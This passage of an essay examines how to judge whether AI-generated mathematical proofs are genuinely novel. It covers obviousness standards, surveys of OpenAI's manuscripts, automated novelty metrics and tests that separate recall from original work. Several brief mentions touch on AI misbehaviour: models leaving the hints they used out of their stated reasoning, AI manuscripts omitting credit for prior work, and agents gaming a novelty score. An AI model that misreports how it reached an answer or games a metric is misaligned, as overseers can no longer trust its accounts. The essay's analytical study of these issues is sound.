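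These descriptions are compatible, because an elementary proof uses no heavy machinery but may still be hard to find. Joining the two papers was probably obvious to try, since Kun worked on both and they concern the same kind of approximation. But the theorem in step 2 needs one piece and the theorem in step 1 supplies many, so the two theorems couldn't be combined directly. Under KSR, being obvious to try is evidence of obviousness only if the solutions are also identified and predictable. Nobody had identified a way to match the pieces, so matching them was more than routine.

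Other people's failure to solve this problem is weaker evidence of its difficulty than the problem's age suggests. OpenAI first announced that the ten problems had seen no progress on their main results for at least a decade, and later corrected the statement. The mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio argues that the papers from 2016 and 2019 show that people had not reached a stalemate. Nobody could have combined the two papers before 2019, so only the seven years after that count as a failure to do so, and only for people who knew both.

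### Xie's survey

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by AI, grouped into 372 families. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, surveys 38 families that address especially prominent problems. Xie looks in each for new mathematical instruments, meaning lemmas, constructions and methods of proof that others might use again, and gives them four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
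|---|---|---|
| New | No known precedent, even if the parts are classical | The method used to prove that five colours are not enough to give different colours to all points of the plane that are one unit apart |
| New combination | Known ingredients that nobody appears to have combined or applied in this way | Much of a proof that charged particles moving in their own electromagnetic field never reach infinite momentum in a finite time |
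| Incremental | A refinement or variation of a known technique | Fluid flows that carry out computations under a specially designed force |
| Unclear | The evidence doesn't support a definite grade | One step in a proof about the Kervaire invariant, a problem in topology |

An AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, assigned the grades. It read each family, usually picked out up to three instruments, and compared them with earlier work. For some families it relied on its memory and papers it had already retrieved, without a new literature search. Xie later checked mathematical statements but did not independently validate the novelty judgments. Many families received mixed grades such as "combination leaning new", so Xie doesn't count the families under each grade.

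Even with a perfect literature search, these grades would not test whether a result is obvious. An invention can be new and still differ too little from what was known to deserve a patent, according to a report to Congress that the U.S. Supreme Court quotes in Graham. Similarly, a "new combination" may be one that any specialist would have made if asked. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, suggest a stricter definition: a theorem is new to an agent only if the agent can't easily prove it from what it already knows. Under this definition, a theorem that follows in one line isn't new, even if nobody has written it down.

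Xie's survey is more informative about what AI systems combine. One recurring pattern is "established methods in new settings". For example, an OpenAI manuscript proves that Thompson's group F is not amenable. Roughly, a group is amenable if it contains finite sets that hardly change when its operations act on them. The proof assumes that F has such a set and gives each member a "colour", a point in an infinite-dimensional ball. It finds each colour by averaging other colours and applying a map that moves every point by at least a fixed distance. If F were amenable, the averages would have to agree in a way that this map makes impossible.

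Benyamini and Sternfeld published the theorem that supplies this kind of map in 1983. Under KSR, reusing a technique on similar devices is obvious if a skilled person would see that it improves them in the same way. But a theorem about maps of a ball doesn't look like a tool for studying F. The theorem had been available for more than 40 years, and the question about F was prominent, so others' failure to make the connection is reasonable evidence that it was hard to see.

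The grade for a proof about matrix multiplication is harder to interpret. The proof shows that the number of operations needed to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers grows no faster than about n^2.25. In the survey's table, Xie grades the proof's central idea "new as a proof" of such a bound, but notes elsewhere that the argument follows a template in a 2026 paper by Alman and Li. Both can be true if the grade refers only to a new use of the template. But someone who reads only the grade is likely to overestimate how much the AI added.

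### Missing credit

Alman and Li's paper is also missing from the manuscript's citations. A similar omission caused a public dispute over another of Astra's ten results, which improves the best known limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space of very many dimensions. According to Scientific American, the proof depends on an argument that the paper presents as original but that Steven Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016. Miller accuses OpenAI of plagiarism. OpenAI said that it takes responsibility for the results and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians, and that it planned small updates to the paper.

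Even if Miller's complaint is entirely justified, it does not settle whether Astra's integration step was routine. The limit is still an improvement and the proof is correct. To judge the step, an examiner should add Miller's argument to the list of components and see how much work remained. As with Schwartz's Möbius band problem, adding the missing citation would not change the answer.

Missing citations do make novelty harder to judge, because readers give the solver credit for ideas that came from someone else. They can also hide the fact that a solver knew about earlier work. Xie describes several cases under the heading "rediscovery without citation". One is the proof about charged particles, which works roughly like this:

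1. Bound a particle's total change of momentum over a short time, rather than the force on it at each moment.
2. Deduce that the nth doubling of the momentum takes at least a time c/n, for some fixed number c.
3. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, infinitely many doublings would take forever. The momentum therefore can't become infinite in a finite time.

Step 1 relies on an idea that Cheverry and Ibrahim had already used. The manuscript doesn't mention them, but OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning cites them six times. The word "rediscovery" is therefore misleading, because their work was clearly part of the model's reasoning. Xie still treats the doubling argument in the later steps as new. This case combines a new integration step with an existing component that the model used without crediting.

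Wood makes a related point about the unit distance proof, which also omitted closely related work. If a human author had left that work out, mathematicians would assume the author didn't know about it, because their professional norms require them to cite work that influenced them. They can't assume this about a model that has in some sense seen all the earlier literature. A missing citation is therefore some evidence that a human worked independently, but almost no evidence that an AI system did.

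### Is recombination different from inventing concepts?

Some mathematicians accept that AI systems make surprising combinations but doubt that they can do anything deeper. Even Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model behind the unit distance result "did not invent something fundamentally new", as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports. Writing in ScienceAlert, the mathematician Melissa Lee says that AI models excel at expertise and persistence, but she thinks it is unclear whether they can make conceptual leaps that change how people understand a problem.

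*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) makes the best case that the two differ in kind. By 1824 Abel had shown that no general formula using roots solves every equation of degree five. Yet some of these equations, such as x⁵ = 2, can be solved using roots, while others, such as x⁵ = x + 1, cannot. No list of examples could explain the difference. Galois explained it by introducing a new kind of mathematical object, a group of permutations of an equation's solutions, and showing that the structure of this group determines whether the equation can be solved using roots.

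Gangloff's other main example is Alan Turing, who in 1936 formalised the work of a human clerk following a rulebook as a mathematical object, the Turing machine. A search program can score candidates once someone has decided what kind of thing to search for, such as a set or a sequence. But before Turing could compare ways of formalising a clerk's work, he had to see that work as something to formalise. Gangloff concludes that a system limited to recombining existing kinds of object could not do this, however long it ran.

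The conclusion follows if current systems are limited in this way, which Gangloff admits is a conjecture based on what they have produced so far. There is some evidence for it. Xie found no new foundational theory in the 38 families, and Bloom notes that the unit distance result brought no powerful new geometric tools. But these systems were answering questions that people had already posed. A solver that can settle a question with existing theory has little reason to invent a new one, so these results aren't a good test of whether the systems could invent one.

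The argument for a difference of degree starts from the fact that new concepts are also made of old ones. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in KSR that discoveries are almost necessarily combinations of what is, in some sense, already known. One of Gangloff's own examples supports this. Kolmogorov and Sinai solved part of a classification problem in pure mathematics by adapting entropy, a concept from physics. Their work was a great conceptual advance, but it also looks like one of Xie's established methods in a new setting.

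Barkeshli and colleagues show why "mere recombination" can be difficult. If you start with ten statements and repeatedly join the results in pairs, the number of statements grows from 10 to about 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Almost all of them are worthless, so most of the work is choosing which ones to keep. Inventing a concept could mean finding a combination worth naming because it shortens many later proofs. Gowers similarly expects that any advantage human mathematicians keep over AI systems will be in efficiency, rather than in doing things AI systems can't do at all.

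This second view explains more convincingly where concepts come from, but it doesn't show that an agent good at combining theorems will also be good at finding concepts. Barkeshli and colleagues themselves list proposing new definitions separately from proving new theorems among the abilities an agent for mathematical discovery should have, and an examiner should test the two separately too.

The reuse rule requires only the ability to combine known results. The test is whether a solver worked out a solution, and people solve most problems without inventing a concept. The unit distance proof introduced no new kind of object, and nearly all its components were already in print, but it let the degree grow, a step experts had considered too unpromising to pursue.

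## Measuring novelty from the finished proof

Nine mathematicians studied the disproof of the unit distance conjecture and described what was unusual about it. Most AI proofs will never get that much attention, since OpenAI alone published more than 700 manuscripts in one day. In 2026, researchers built three systems designed to measure novelty automatically by comparing a finished proof with a *reference library*, a stated body of earlier results. If such a measure worked, an examiner could replace an opinion about a solution's originality with a calculation that anyone can repeat.

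A program can list every library theorem that a Lean proof uses, because Lean looks up each one when it checks the proof. The citations in a published paper may be incomplete, since authors choose what to cite.

### Unexpected components

Somani (2026), in *PriorProof*, measures how unusual a proof's components were when its author wrote it. For each theorem in Mathlib, the program does the following:

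1. List the earlier results that the proof uses. Remove routine bookkeeping, and replace any brand-new helper lemma with the older results behind it.
2. Sort these results into families. A result that appears at least five times in the older library is a family of its own, and a rarer one joins a wider group, such as everything in the same part of the library.
3. Go back to Mathlib as it stood at the start of that quarter of the year, and find the 32 theorems with the most similar statements. The new theorem's proof plays no part in this search.
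4. Use the proofs of those 32 theorems to estimate a probability q for each family. (In topology, the field Somani tested, they get 90% of the weight. The rest comes from the theorem's neighbours in the library and from the library as a whole.)
5. Add up the surprise: S = w₁(−log q₁) + w₂(−log q₂) + ..., where each w is a weight that is larger for less common components.

The quantity −log q is called *surprisal*. It is 0 for something certain and grows as the probability falls. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.3 gives 1.2 and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

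Using an old version of the library matters because successful techniques spread. A method that was surprising in 2024 may be standard by 2026, and a comparison with today's Mathlib would then make the original proof look routine. Somani also trained a separate similarity model for each quarter, so that later proofs could not influence the search. However, the existing language model Somani started from may have been trained on some later mathematics.

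To test the scores, Somani paid four topologists $1,500 each to compare pairs of proofs from Mathlib and choose the one that took the less standard route. Somani later excluded one who spent a median of about seven seconds on each comparison and often gave a different answer when the same pair came up again. That left three topologists and 76 different pairs.

PriorProof agreed with the majority of the three mathematicians on 53 of the 76 pairs, or 70%, where guessing would give about 38. It agreed on 11 of the 12 pairs that Somani had picked by hand as clear contrasts, and on 42 of the other 64, or 66%. The mathematicians were unanimous on only 49 pairs, so nobody should expect PriorProof to match the majority every time.

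Somani also asked language models the question, and the best of four combinations of model and instructions agreed with the majority on 60 pairs. The model alone was right on 15 pairs and PriorProof alone on 8. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still happen about one time in five, so the study doesn't establish that the model is better. Reporting the best of four combinations also slightly overstates the model's accuracy.

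PriorProof has some practical advantages over asking a language model. Anyone can see how much each family added to a score, whereas the best model changed its answer on 17 of 100 comparisons when Somani reran it. A larger gap between two PriorProof scores may also mean that the comparison is more reliable. In the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps, PriorProof agreed with the mathematicians on 16 of 19, compared with 12 of 19 in the quarter with the smallest. This is weak evidence because each group has so few pairs.

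### The missing connection

The reuse rule is about integration, the step of joining the components, but this score doesn't measure that step. Its formula has a term for each family and none for the pair. Suppose a proof uses two families, each with probability 0.3 and weight 1. Each family adds about 1.2, so the score is about 2.4. It would be the same whether hundreds of earlier proofs had joined these two families or nobody had ever thought of joining them.

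The score can still identify proofs that use tools from distant fields. The unit distance disproof would probably score high, because few people would expect class field theory in a proof about points in the plane. Astra's proof that some group is not sofic would probably score lower, because its two main components were already theorems about approximating groups, and the new part was a way to make them fit together.

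Somani acknowledges that the score measures unexpected families, not unexpected connections between familiar ones, and says it is not an originality detector. An awkward proof can score high because it takes a strange detour, while an original idea may score low because it needs only standard results.

Length also affects the score. In the study, the families that proofs used had an average surprisal of about 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 25,000. If all weights were equal, a proof with a few more components would therefore nearly always score higher, even if the extra components did nothing interesting.

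An obvious fix is to score pairs of families. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) did something similar for scientific papers in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, treating references that rarely appear together as a sign of novelty. In Lean proofs, a pair that appears in a quarter of earlier proofs would have a surprisal of 1.4, and a pair that appears in one in a thousand would have 6.9. Somani suggests work on connections as a next step.

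Scoring pairs of families would bring the measure closer to the integration step, but pairs are much harder to estimate. A library with 1,000 families has 499,500 possible pairs. Mathematicians have never joined most of them, usually because there was no reason to, so a pair that is new to the library may be valuable or irrelevant. Even a good score for pairs would not measure what is new in the solution to the divisibility problem. Many proofs about whole numbers use both the pigeonhole principle and factorisation, but the new idea in this one was to join them by using odd parts as the boxes.

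### A proof with a known integration step

A good way to check a measure of novelty is to apply it to a proof whose new part experts have already identified. *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* (Alpöge and Furman, 2026) presents such a proof, which an unreleased version of Claude found in August 2026.

The Riemann zeta function is closely connected to the prime numbers. Its zeros are the points where it equals 0, and the Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all of them, apart from an easily described set, lie on a particular line. Claude proved, without assuming the hypothesis, that at least two thirds of the zeros outside that set are on the line and simple, meaning that they don't coincide with another zero. The previous record was five twelfths.

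Much of the argument was already available. In 1973 Montgomery had shown that at least two thirds of the zeros are simple if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Other mathematicians later showed that the central calculation doesn't need the hypothesis. The remaining difficulty was that zeros off the line could contribute negative terms to a sum that had to be positive. Claude got around it like this:

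1. Put information about N zeros into a large square table of numbers, called a matrix. Split it into one part for the simple zeros on the line and another for all the rest. The rank of the first part, which is the number of independent rows it has, is at most the number of simple zeros on the line.
2. Calculate two totals for the whole matrix. The numbers on its diagonal add up to about N, and the squares of all its entries add up to about 4N/3.
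3. Apply a *rank-trace inequality*, which turns these totals into a lower limit for the rank. Here the limit is about 4N − 2N − 4N/3, which is 2N/3.

Alpöge and Furman know of no earlier argument that used the rank together with the sum of squares. Under the reuse rule, step 2 relies on known components, and the integration step joins them to the rank through the inequality.

### Can a search rebuild each step?

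In *Proof Perplexity*, Das and Banerjee (2026) scored the Lean version of this proof, which has 2,399 steps, counting every lemma and definition. They asked how easily a program could recover each step from Mathlib, not only which components the step uses.

1. *Recovery by search.* A prover gets the statement of a step, all the earlier steps of the proof and a shortlist of 500 results from Mathlib. It may make at most 50 moves. The score is 1 − (length of the rebuilt proof) / (size of the original). If the search fails, the score is 1/501, the chance of picking the right option at random from the shortlist and one option that does nothing.
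2. *Statistical typicality.* Compare the step's size and the results it cites with those of other steps in each area of Mathlib. The comparison uses Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the fact that some features vary more than others. The score is the probability that an ordinary step in the best-fitting area would lie at least this far from the centre.
3. *Combined recoverability.* Take the smaller of the two scores. A step therefore counts as easy to recover only if a search can rebuild it cheaply and it also looks typical.
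4. *Invention fraction.* Call a step highly surprising if its combined recoverability is 0.2 or less. Add up the sizes of these steps and divide by the size of the whole proof.

The result for Claude's proof was 0.958. (The *proof perplexity* of the title is an average of the surprisal of all steps, converted to a scale from 1 to 501, and came to 388.) A few of the steps show how the scores work:

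| Step | Size | Rebuilt length | Search score | Typicality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-trace inequality | 150 | 13 | 0.913 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Von Neumann's trace inequality | 85 | 85 | 0.002 | 0.446 | 0.002 |
| Subtraction rule for certain forms | 8 | 2 | 0.750 | 1.000 | 0.750 |
| A small lemma, rtrace_hat | 8 | 8 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.002 |
| A very large estimate, Sgrid_le_near | 3,077,374,112 | 3,077,374,112 | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.002 |

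The rank-trace inequality makes Claude's argument work, and its scores show the pattern one would hope for. Its search score is 1 − 13/150, or 0.913, so its parts were available and a short proof exists. Its typicality is only 0.048, so hardly any step in Mathlib resembles it. Das and Banerjee conclude that it combines available parts in an unusual way.

This success is weaker evidence than it looks, because Das and Banerjee already knew which inequality was important. At least 1,995 of the 2,399 steps have a lower combined score than that inequality. Someone who didn't know the proof and started with the most surprising steps would have had to look through all of those before reaching it.

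One of them is von Neumann's trace inequality, from 1937. Mathlib didn't contain it until this project added it, so the search could not find it and the step got the lowest possible score. Its typicality of 0.446 correctly suggests ordinary linear algebra, but only the lower of the two scores counts. Alpöge and Furman report that the project also had to add Sylvester's law of inertia, another classical theorem, and took several results from a separate Lean project on the prime number theorem. A low score for any of these would result from a gap in Mathlib rather than a new idea.

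### What the invention fraction can mean

Das and Banerjee describe 0.958 as a certificate that the proof isn't recoverable from Mathlib. They warn that it doesn't count new ideas, so it doesn't mean Claude invented 96% of the proof. Even the claim that the proof isn't recoverable depends on some awkward details.

The fraction weights steps by the size of their Lean code, which has little to do with how important they are. The largest step in the table is highly typical of Mathlib, yet it weighs about 20 million times as much as the rank-trace inequality. If we count steps instead, 2,032 of 2,399 (85%) are highly surprising. The weights may also need checking, because an appendix gives the largest as 68,703, while the table gives it as more than 3 billion.

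The search score also doesn't distinguish a failed attempt to rebuild a step from a successful one that produces a proof of the same length. Both get the lowest score, because a failed attempt is assigned the original length. This affects short steps most, since they leave little room for a shorter proof. Das and Banerjee also took the rebuilt lengths from an analysis of the finished Lean code, not from the log of a working prover, and they don't claim that a system such as AlphaProof would get the same results.

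The main problem is that Das and Banerjee give nothing to compare 0.958 with, because they scored only this proof. If someone formalised a chapter of an old textbook that Mathlib doesn't cover, many of its steps might be just as hard to recover, even though every idea in them would be decades old. Scoring a few such chapters would show how much of the 0.958 comes from gaps in the library.

The deepest problem is that the search is given the statement of each step, and better coverage would not solve this. In the divisibility problem, a step might be "Among any n+1 numbers from 1 to 2n, two have the same odd part." A prover given this statement only has to prove it and doesn't have to think of using odd parts, which was the difficult decision.

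The same applies to Claude's proof. Alpöge and Furman call the rank-trace inequality an elementary consequence of von Neumann's. A good prover could probably prove the inequality once someone had written it down, but recognizing that it was worth writing down would be much harder. The search score measures how hard each lemma is to prove, while much of the integration step consists of choosing the lemmas.

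### Has someone already proved it?

*Beyond Correctness* (Porto, 2026) presents the third system, AViD, which looks for earlier versions of a theorem and its proof. AViD starts from a paper written for human readers. A language model translates each statement into Lean, and AViD then runs up to three tests.

1. *Triviality.* Let six of Lean's automatic methods try to prove the statement, with a limit of 10 seconds each, or 30 for the most thorough. If any of them succeeds, the result is trivial.
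2. *Prior existence.* Search Mathlib for the theorem. If it isn't there, search two indexes that together hold about 17 million statements from papers and textbooks. A language model then judges whether an older match is equivalent, more general, more specific or different.
3. *Distance between proofs.* If Mathlib already has the theorem, compare the new proof with the one in the library. A known theorem can still have a new proof.

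The last test would be useful for the zeta function, where *A new proof that more than 2/3 of the zeros* (2026) reached Claude's result by another approach a month later. The theorem was already known, so the novelty has to be in the proof.

AViD compares the sets of library results that two proofs use, after removing basic machinery that almost every Lean proof relies on. For sets A and B, the *Jaccard distance* is

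d(A, B) = 1 − (number of results in both sets) / (number of results in at least one).

The distance is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Porto's example is a pair of proofs that √2 is irrational. Together they use 18 results, of which 5 appear in both, so the distance is 1 − 5/18, or 0.72. AViD counts two proofs as different if the distance between them is above 0.5.

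Porto, who judged the pair before measuring it, also considered the proofs genuinely different. However, one uses divisibility and the other counts factors of 2, much like the halving and counting proofs discussed earlier, each of which leads easily to the other. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* classifies a comparable pair as "similar", a middle category between the same proof and a dissimilar one. The distance can be exact to two decimal places without showing whether the ideas differ.

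The distance also depends on how the library is organised. Suppose the divisibility proof for powers of 2 and the translator's proof for powers of 3 each use three library results: the pigeonhole principle, a rule for dividing powers, and a factorisation lemma. If the library states the factorisation once for all primes, both proofs use the same three results and the distance is 0. If it has one lemma for 2 and another for 3, the proofs share two of the four results they use between them and the distance is 0.5, even though the translator did the same amount of work.

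Porto found a related problem in Lean translations of Euclid's and Euler's proofs that there are infinitely many primes. Both translations cited Mathlib's theorem for this result, and the difference between the proofs disappeared. A comparison can also make two versions of the same argument look different. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* compared Lean proofs by everything they depend on, directly or indirectly. A short proof that cites Mathlib's version of Euclid's argument was further from a written-out version of Euclid's proof than Goldbach's proof was, even though Goldbach used a different argument.

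Little evidence supports the threshold of 0.5. Porto tried it on five pairs, and the verdicts all matched Porto's own judgement. But three of the pairs had distances of 0 or 1, so nearly any threshold would have classified them correctly. The pair about primes had a distance of exactly 0.5 because its proofs used only two results between them. The remaining pair, about √2, shows only that the threshold should be below 0.72.

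### A test on duplicated papers

To see whether AViD can recognise old results, Porto looked for mathematics papers that their authors had withdrawn from the preprint server arXiv because someone else had already proved the result. This is a clever choice, since the authors themselves say their work isn't new. Porto collected 26 usable papers and studied five in depth, along with five comparison papers that nobody had withdrawn.

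The language model produced Lean statements for seven of the ten. AViD didn't recognise any of the withdrawn papers as a duplicate. Its only match was for a comparison paper, whose Lean version contained only half of the theorem. Porto identifies three obstacles that would also affect other systems.

The first is that Lean can accept code that doesn't say what the paper says. In an early run, all five files were empty, and Lean found no errors in them. When Porto required some content, the model defined a special kind of number simply as "true". Later versions left out the theorem, or stated only one direction of a theorem that had two. Porto finally checked the seven translations by hand. All four from withdrawn papers were faithful, but none of the three from comparison papers were. (Porto had chosen the language model for its performance on the same five withdrawn papers, which may explain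 part of the difference.)

The second obstacle is that the indexes don't cover enough earlier work. Twelve of the 26 withdrawal notices named the earlier work, but when Porto searched both indexes for each named work, none appeared. Most were older than electronic preprints, and one result went back to Hardy and Littlewood in about 1928. People who unknowingly prove a known result may often be repeating something old and obscure, which an index is likely to lack. A better similarity measure can't help when the earlier result is missing from the index.

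The third is that other researchers can repeat the experiment only if someone has saved copies of the source files. AViD needs these files, but arXiv removes them when an author withdraws a paper. Porto checked 25 other papers that their authors had withdrawn for duplication and found no source files for any of them.

AViD did not use the Jaccard distance in this test because it translated only the theorems' statements, not their proofs. Nobody has yet shown that this distance can detect a reused proof in a real paper. The triviality test has better support, since it made no mistakes on 22 theorems with a clear right answer.

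AViD also judges each statement separately, so, as Porto points out, it would miss a paper whose novelty lies in combining known results. Such a paper might consist of familiar lemmas and one short theorem at the end. This is a serious gap for the reuse rule, since a solver who assembles known components does this kind of work.

### Evidence in the proof itself

A finished Lean proof can still be used to check some useful things, such as whether the solver relied on the result it was supposed to prove. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* examined a Lean proof that there are infinitely many primes. The proof shows that the sum of the reciprocals of the primes, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + ..., grows without limit, which would be impossible if there were finitely many primes. This argument looks quite unlike Euclid's, but Mathlib's proof about the sum depends, through a chain of nine citations, on Mathlib's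 theorem that there are infinitely many primes.

Lean correctly accepts this proof, because the library proves the theorem at the end of the chain by Euclid's method and nothing is circular. An examiner who wanted an independent proof would still want to know that it relies on that theorem. Finding the chain required a hand-compiled list of library theorems that obviously imply the result and a search through everything the proof depends on. This check gives clear evidence that a Lean proof relies on a finished solution in the library, without estimating how surprising anything is.

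Measuring novelty from a proof's list of dependencies works only if the finished solution is in the library. Three AI systems took the main idea of their Möbius band proofs from a paper by Richard Schwartz. If someone translated those proofs into Lean, the code would contain its own proof of that idea, and nothing in it would point to Schwartz. The list includes only the theorems a proof cites, so it misses any argument that a solver reuses without citing a theorem.

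Comparing dependencies between theorems doesn't solve this. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* found that proofs of the same theorem shared 58% of the library results behind them on average, while proofs of different theorems shared 50%. The closest pairs from different theorems were similar in style, not in idea. None of the paper's measures could reliably detect when the proof of a new theorem uses an old idea, as a translator's proof does.

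These scores are more useful for deciding what experts should read first. A large gap in PriorProof scores might be a reason to read one manuscript before another, and a small Jaccard distance a reason to compare a proof with an older one. Somani recommends this kind of use and advises against using the scores to establish plagiarism or assign credit. Using them as a training target would also encourage agents to add rare theorems just to raise the score.

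Better libraries and formulas could remove many of the errors in these measures, but not all of them. If the assembler and the reciter write the same proof word for word, PriorProof, Proof Perplexity, AViD and any other formula that uses only the proof and the library must give both solvers the same result.

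## How to tell whether a solution was recalled or worked out

An examiner needs evidence from outside the proof to tell whether someone assembled it from known results or recited it. With a student, that evidence is often available. A student who copied the proof had to get it from somewhere, and a library record, a browser history or an honest answer may show where.

A language model leaves far less evidence of whether it recalled a solution or worked it out. Training slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model for each passage of text, but doesn't record which passages shaped which abilities. The model also doesn't open a file when it writes a proof from memory, so there is no lookup to trace.

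An examiner can ask the model how it found the proof, but the answer may be wrong. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer added. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may disclose more, but a derivation that never mentions a known proof is still weak evidence that the model didn't use one.

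### Training with and without a text

Researchers can still measure what difference a text made. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define *counterfactual memorisation* as the expected performance on an item when it is in the training data, minus the expected performance when it is not:

mem(x) = E[performance on x, trained with x] − E[performance on x, trained without x].

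"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" estimates how much a model's predictions on a text depend on having trained on that text. For each of three collections of about two million texts, the researchers trained 400 small models. Each model got a random quarter of the texts, so about 100 models had trained on any given text and about 300 had not. A text's score is the difference between the two groups' accuracy at predicting its next token, which is a word or part of a word. An announcement written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it got 65 percentage points more of its tokens right than the other models did. A report on stock options scored only 0.04, because many other articles followed the same template and the models could learn it without that particular copy.

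A famous proof is like the template. It appears in so many textbooks that removing one copy would change almost nothing, so its score would be near zero even if every model had memorized it. To apply the idea to the reuse rule, an examiner has to remove every copy of the finished solution at once, along with rewordings and versions that need only routine changes, but keep the components. In this *removal test*, the examiner asks whether the agent would still solve the problem if it had learned the components but not the finished solution.

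For the divisibility problem, the developer would delete every proof of the theorem, including those for particular values of n, but keep the pigeonhole principle and the factorisation. Suppose the developer trains 20 models with the proofs and 20 without, and each model tries the problem ten times. Here are some invented results for this problem and two others:

| Problem | Solved with the finished solution in training | Solved without it | Difference |
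|---|---|---|---|
| Divisibility problem | 190 of 200 (95%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 35 points |
| Problem that needs a famous trick | 190 of 200 (95%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 93 points |
| Extremely hard problem | 6 of 200 (3%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 1 point |

The last column shows counterfactual memorisation, but the reuse rule depends more on the column before it. The extremely hard problem has the lowest memorisation of the three, and the models can hardly solve it. Zhang and colleagues saw the same thing with their hardest texts, which scored low because even models trained on them couldn't learn them.

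The figures also don't show where any single proof came from. If having the finished solution never makes a model do worse, 35 of every 95 successes on the divisibility problem depended on it. The models would have managed the other 60 without it, but they may have recited it anyway, as a capable student may copy an answer to save time. The removal test measures what an agent can do, which is enough for an examiner assessing ability. It isn't enough for deciding who deserves credit for a particular proof, because whether the proof is an agent's own work depends on how the agent produced it.

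### Ways to remove a solution

Training 40 frontier models to mark one exam question is impractical, but *TRAP* (2026), a paper about reducing memorisation, shows that two can be enough in principle. If one model trains on a random half of the texts and the other on the remaining half, the difference between them on a given text is an unbiased estimate of the effect of including that text. The estimate is noisy because it also depends on how the other texts were split and on chance in the training. An examiner could reduce the noise by removing the solutions to 100 problems and averaging the results, but the average would reveal more about the agent than about any one proof.

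Another option is *unlearning*, which tries to delete knowledge from a model after training. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes deleting a theorem this way and then asking the model to prove it again in Lean. Yang has not yet run the experiment, and would delete much more than the reuse rule requires, including the lemmas that lead to the theorem. For the divisibility problem, that could include the pigeonhole principle. A model that failed would therefore have failed a harder test than the reuse rule sets.

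Even under the reuse rule, the examiner must decide whether to delete the lemma that two of the chosen numbers share an odd part, because the theorem follows from it in one line. The examiner therefore still has to draw the blurred boundary between components and finished solutions when choosing what to delete.

Unlearning can also remove too little or too much. As Yang explains, some methods only suppress knowledge, and a different prompt or a little more training brings it back, so a model that passes may be remembering what the procedure failed to remove. Related pieces of knowledge are also hard to separate, so the procedure may damage components, and a model that fails may simply have lost the pigeonhole principle. Yang suggests checking that the model still does well on unrelated tests. For the reuse rule, it would be more useful to test the model on other problems that need the same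 components.

A cleaner method is to choose the training texts by date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930. An examiner could give it Erdős and Szekeres's theorem about increasing and decreasing sequences, which appeared in 1935, long after the pigeonhole principle. Talkie's makers avoided using modern AI tools to read scanned pages, because such tools can insert present-day facts into old documents.

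Such models still need checking for leaks. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tests several of them, including its own TypewriterLM, with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff suggests that later text got into the training data. Descriptions of events also became increasingly hard for the models to predict starting around their cutoff dates, as expected if the cutoffs mostly worked.

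The drawback is that a cutoff date also removes every later component. A fairly small model that has read only old books may also be too weak to prove much, so only its successes would be informative. Telling a modern model to behave as if it were 1930 would be far easier, but *Time Machine Experiments* warns that this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge.

### New problems and altered ones

Examiners don't need to delete anything if they choose problems whose solutions never reached the model. First Proof used problems with unpublished solutions. For its second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues also told contributors not to discuss their problems with any AI system, except through services that kept no data. This precaution matters because mathematicians now routinely put unpublished drafts into AI tools.

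Testing a model on a problem posed after its training ended gives similar protection, though the solution may be older than the problem, as it was for Erdős problem 707. Neither method rules out translation, as Schwartz's Möbius band problem showed.

If a problem is already public, an examiner can change it. MATH-Perturb altered 279 problems so that the old method no longer worked. Accuracy on these harder versions was about 16 percentage points lower than on the originals for OpenAI's o1-mini and 13 points lower for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, both strong models in early 2025. Some wrong answers suggested recall because the model had applied the old method even though it no longer worked. A solver reciting from memory would make the same mistake if it answered a question about numbers with no common factor by sorting them by their odd parts.

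Much of a drop like this may occur because the new problems are harder. To separate difficulty from recall, the examiner needs to test solvers who have never seen the originals. If their accuracy falls by 10 points and the model's by 16, recall has to explain only the remaining 6. That difference is measured across a group of problems, so it can't show which of the model's original answers came from memory.

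### Tracing an answer to its sources

A few developers publish their training data, so anyone can search it for a solution, but for most leading models only the developer can do this. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches trillions of tokens of training text for exact matches with what its OLMo models write. It will find a proof recited word for word but miss one that the model has reworded. A match doesn't prove recall either. The divisibility proof is probably in every large collection of web text, and a model could still have worked it out.

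*Influence methods* estimate how much each training document affected a particular answer. Zhang and colleagues extended their measure to do this by comparing how well models handle one text when they are trained with and without another. This measures influence directly, but it again requires training many models. The *influence function* takes less computation, using a single trained model to estimate how its output would change if one document counted slightly more in training. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have found such estimates fragile and still computationally demanding.

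*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) used influence functions to rank five million training documents by their influence on the answers of language models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential documents. For simple mathematical questions it usually didn't, and many of the influential documents showed how to do the same kind of calculation.

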